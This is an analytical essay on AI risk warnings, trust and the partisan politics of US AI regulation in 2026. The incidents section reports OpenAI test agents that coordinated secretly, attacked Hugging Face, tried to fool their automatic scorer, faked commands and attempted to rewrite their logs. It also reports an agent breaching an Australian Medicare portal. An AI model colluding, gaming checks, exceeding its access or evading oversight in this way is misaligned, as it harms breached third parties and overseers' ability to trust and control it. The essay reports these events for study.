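Modest forecasts are therefore much safer for a warner's reputation, though not completely safe. After ten separate forecasts of 10% and no harm, a listener's belief that the warner is reliable would fall from 50% to about 28%. The same arithmetic explains the preparedness paradox. If precautions have cut a 90% risk to 1%, harm is equally unlikely whether the warner is reliable or not, so the listener's belief should stay at 50%. A listener who doesn't know about the precautions will wrongly cut it to 9%. But an alarmist can also claim that precautions prevented the harm, so the listener needs independent evidence that they worked.

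AI safety experts shouldn't always give low numbers, because some of them sincerely think catastrophe is the most likely outcome. For them, a cautious 10% would be the same kind of reassuring half-truth that damaged trust during the pandemic. Others fear that hedged warnings won't get politicians to act in time. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks the constant talk of extinction has already made things worse, although he believes AI has many real risks. The example can't settle how confident experts' warnings should be, but it does show that someone who says 90% is risking nearly all of their credibility on a single outcome.

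### The 2026 incidents

The false-alarm argument became harder to make in 2026, because some of the harms researchers had warned about occurred. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack.

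The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long warned about AI, called this "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more surprised. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that she had expected a few separate escapes by agents looking for answers to their tests. But the agents already had a way to get the answers, and most of those that attacked wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some sacrificed their own tasks to help the others, and about 7% of the records the investigators studied contained faked commands.

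The attack is good evidence for the general warning that AI agents might cooperate, deceive and break out of tests, but much weaker evidence for the warning about extinction. Cotra thinks the attack could be most of the way to a takeover that begins inside an AI company. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to run a hidden operation there that their developers can't easily remove. That date is unusually near, which puts her credibility at some risk. But she is forecasting what agents will be able to do, not what they will do, and outsiders wouldn't see a well-hidden operation anyway, so the lack of any visible sign of one in spring 2027 wouldn't clearly prove her wrong.

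Incidents also persuade people less if they already distrust the source. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) writes on the conservative site HotAir that the agents did what they were told in a defective test environment. He suggests that someone may have staged the incidents behind the panic, but admits he has no direct proof. He is right that the containment failed, but nobody told the agents to set up a message board and attack another company. His suspicion still has a logic. In the worked example, if a listener thinks an alarmist is as likely to stage an incident as a reliable warner is to be right about one, the incident should leave belief at 50%.

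Openness is the obvious answer to that suspicion, but OpenAI was only partly open. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside groups to examine only the period from July 7 to 13. Cotra says the agents failed to rewrite their records during that week, but she can't rule out that they succeeded later. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which is far more access than outsiders usually get.

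OpenAI was slower to disclose a breach in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told the government on September 10, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Officials read the email a day later and took nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

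Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologized for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had told officials that it found no sign of access to patient records. After the apology, Albanese called the company "very constructive and open" in its dealings with the government since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

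Late disclosure hurts the credibility of honest warners. Suppose someone had given a 10% chance that an AI agent would break into a government system that June. Australians didn't learn of the break-in until September, so for almost three months they would have counted this as a forecast that hadn't come true. With the numbers above, their belief in the warner would have slipped to 48%, when it should have risen to 91%.

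Late disclosure also gives people a reason to doubt a company's other statements, including its warnings. The damage could spread to independent AI safety experts if the public doesn't distinguish them from the companies. These experts have the most to gain from prompt disclosure, because they depend on the companies for much of the evidence that would show whether their own warnings were right.

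## Whether AI risk is becoming a partisan issue, and whom the public distrusts

By December 2026, AI had divided American politicians less clearly along party lines than COVID-19 had. Members of both parties had proposed limits on the most advanced systems, though Democrats had responded more eagerly to the latest warnings, which a Republican president had dismissed. With AI, people mostly distrust the companies that precautions would restrict, whereas during the pandemic many distrusted the agencies that asked for precautions.

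### How a technical question becomes partisan

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguish two ways of making policy. Usually a small circle of officials, committees and interest groups handles an issue, treats it as technical and changes the rules a little at a time. But a disaster, a social movement or a new moral framing in the press can push the issue into open party conflict, where policy may change suddenly.

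Public health became partisan in 2020, as gun control did in the late 1970s. At the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention, members shifted the group's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Some states later dropped permits for carrying guns, while others expanded background checks. Most people in both parties still support some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. If AI became equally partisan, modest rules such as testing and disclosure requirements might survive while the parties fought over a pause in AI development. Someone who thinks those rules are enough therefore has less reason to worry about politicization than someone who thinks only a treaty will prevent catastrophe.

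People who want to keep AI risk out of party conflict have borrowed ideas from issues that stayed mostly technical, such as aviation safety and the ozone layer. They suggest that experts from both political camps sign joint statements and brief Congress every year, and that experts and ordinary citizens discuss the issue in forums before the parties take positions. They want AI safety experts to stay neutral toward AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as biased models and that many conservatives associate with the left. They also want AI companies to report safety incidents to a shared, confidential database, much as American pilots report near misses.

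The response to ozone depletion is probably too hopeful a model for AI. The evidence of damage to the ozone layer was clear, and industry helped design the solution. Researchers still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a pause would threaten the AI companies' main business. People report mistakes more candidly when nobody can use the reports against them, but the public can't check a confidential database, and OpenAI's slow disclosure of the Medicare breach angered the Australian government.

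### Whether to avoid politics, publicity or neither

Advocates of AI safety disagree more sharply about how to deal with the parties. Some want AI safety experts to say nothing in public about unrelated causes. They imagine an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, then spends her free time arguing about zoning. Listeners would begin to doubt that she believed the asteroid was a threat, and those who disliked her views on zoning would have a reason to ignore her. By this reasoning, experts can't avoid arguing about treaties or controls on AI chips, but they should keep quiet about housing and the Middle East. The experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden supports this view, since the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal.

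These advocates also cite climate change, but that example weakens their case a little. Climate activists appealed to everyone's concern for their children, and the issue became partisan anyway. Fossil fuel companies had money at stake, and the left already liked the proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements. Both conditions are also true of AI. Staying silent about other causes would remove one source of suspicion, but it wouldn't change either of these conditions.

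Other advocates would rather keep AI out of the headlines. They want to settle as much as possible before AI becomes a major election issue, because Congress can pass bills with votes from both parties when few voters are watching. They expect American parties to divide over any issue that becomes prominent enough, however carefully experts behave. But advocates don't control the news, and laws that few people noticed may have few defenders when a company wants them repealed.

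A smaller group would accept the left as an ally because the left already distrusts corporate power and favors regulation. Critics reply that many people on the left think AI is mostly hype, a view that is hard to reconcile with fear of extinction. Republicans will also hold the White House until January 2029, and some, including Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, are wary of AI.

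*AI populism's safety problem*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes what such an alliance might look like. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal ban on building data centers until Congress passed further legislation, and presented it as a way to protect humanity. Transformer says this populism is not working out quite as traditional AI safety advocates had hoped. A construction ban might slow AI down, but it wouldn't make companies test or secure the models they already have.

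### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by about 2030. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

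More than 100 million people or accounts viewed the post within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

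Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than his predecessors. He thinks the public was more willing to listen because most Americans had turned against data centers earlier in the year. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

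Politicians from both parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced the bill the week before Coxon's warning, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The site called their push for stricter rules a "relatively lonely fight", which suggests that most Democrats had not joined it either.

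President Trump largely dismissed the concerns and said the country must not fall behind China, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, expected this position to set him against both Congress and the industry's leaders. Some conservative outlets still covered the concerns. Fox News interviewed Coxon, and *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on the website of the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly, treated his warning as serious news.

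The Daily Wire, another conservative outlet, attacked him at length, calling the resignation an "op" to help Anthropic get regulations that would hurt its competitors. The article describes Coxon as a political operative because his photo appeared on the website of a British group that ran influence campaigns. It also reports that officers of three nonprofits, all with funding from the same Anthropic investor, shared his post within 15 minutes.

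This is weak evidence of a plot. People who work on AI risk often have the same funders and would naturally share a warning they agreed with. Coxon told Fox that he had not coordinated his resignation with anyone. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but a ban on improving models would hardly make them more valuable. A fairer criticism is that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He also told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would later. That is milder than his public claim that it was not acting responsibly.

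The Daily Wire article nevertheless accepts that AI could be catastrophic and says it would be unwise to leave the companies unregulated. It objects mainly to Democrats writing the rules. Politicization can therefore discredit people who warn about a risk, even among those who share some of their fears. This may be a more immediate problem for AI safety experts than outright disbelief.

The same article cites a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who responded to Coxon by calling for regulation. All were Democrats except Cruz and two House Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna and Nathaniel Moran. This is the clearest sign of a partisan split in the episode, but a count of quick reactions to one post misses some Republicans who want AI rules. It omits Hawley, for example, though a week later he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders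 for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

In a June 2025 Pew survey of the public, roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans were more likely to trust the government to regulate AI effectively, perhaps because their party was in power. The survey predates the 2026 incidents and Coxon's warning, so it can't show whether either has divided the parties.

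Early agreement is also a poor predictor of later agreement. Republicans and Democrats had nearly equal confidence in scientists in April 2020, and the gap opened only as people lived with restrictions and politicians took sides over them. In December 2026, Coxon's warning was three months old and hardly anyone had given up anything for AI safety.

### Party support for the bills in Congress

The parties began cooperating before Coxon resigned. On July 23, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a national framework for governing advanced AI according to its risks. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

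Coxon's warning seemed at first to help a separate effort in the Senate, where Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Two days after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators were considering whether to make companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) called Trump's opposition to regulation an obstacle.

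By the end of September the talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that Cruz and Klobuchar ruled out any committee action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated but still wanted to move forward. Neither negotiator had turned against the idea of a bill, so this looks more like an ordinary legislative deadlock than the partisan hostility that followed the lockdowns.

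Three major proposals were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its original version had equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors, though they may not all support the revision.
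- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. One Republican backs it.

Republican support may shrink as the requirements get tougher, but three bills are too few to establish a pattern, and sponsors are a small and unusual group. Congress had not passed any of these proposals, so most members had not yet had to take a position.

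### Distrust of the companies

Distrust of health agencies hurt public health experts by giving people a reason to resist the precautions that the CDC recommended. Distrust of AI companies could help AI safety experts, because people who distrust a company have a reason to want someone to restrain it. Gallup found in 2026 that only 20% of Americans had confidence in large technology companies.

The backlash against data centers is the best evidence that public distrust already affects policy. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 64% of respondents said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed the industry but moved to pause or restrict construction in summer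 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of that year.

But much of this opposition has little to do with existential risk from AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. A company could ease that worry by paying for its own power supply, without making its models safer. AI safety experts who rely on the backlash could lose allies once electricity bills stop rising.

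Distrust of the companies can also turn into distrust of the warnings, because some of the most prominent warnings come from the companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks later made a similar accusation against an independent group that campaigns for AI safety, so independence from the companies doesn't fully protect advocates from this suspicion.

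Precautions also need someone to enforce them. Trust in the federal government is at a record low, and a person who distrusts both Anthropic and the government might reject a new regulator, or prefer a simple ban that leaves officials less discretion. Low trust in technology companies therefore helps people who want AI restricted in some way, but it less clearly helps those who want an expert agency to decide which models are safe.

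Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in August 2026 that the public is hostile to AI because of a crisis of trust, rather than because of industry leaders' warnings. He is one of those leaders, so he has an interest in this explanation. Critics say the warnings do cause distrust, because when a company says its product might kill everyone and keeps building it, people can reasonably conclude that the company is either reckless or lying.

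The timing partly supports Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and later put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but no comparable public backlash followed. Three opinion trackers found that most people first came to oppose data centers in February and March 2026, months before Coxon's post. However, opinion on data centers is only a rough measure of trust in the companies, and years of warnings may have led people to think badly of the industry before they had a local data center to oppose. Both explanations are probably partly right.

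An experiment could separate them better than polls can. Researchers could show comparable groups of Republicans and Democrats the same warning, attributed to an AI executive, a former employee or a university scientist, then measure trust in the speaker and support for restrictions. No published experiment seems to have done this. The *Nature* study comes closest, but it tested an endorsement of a presidential candidate, which is much more openly partisan than a warning about AI.
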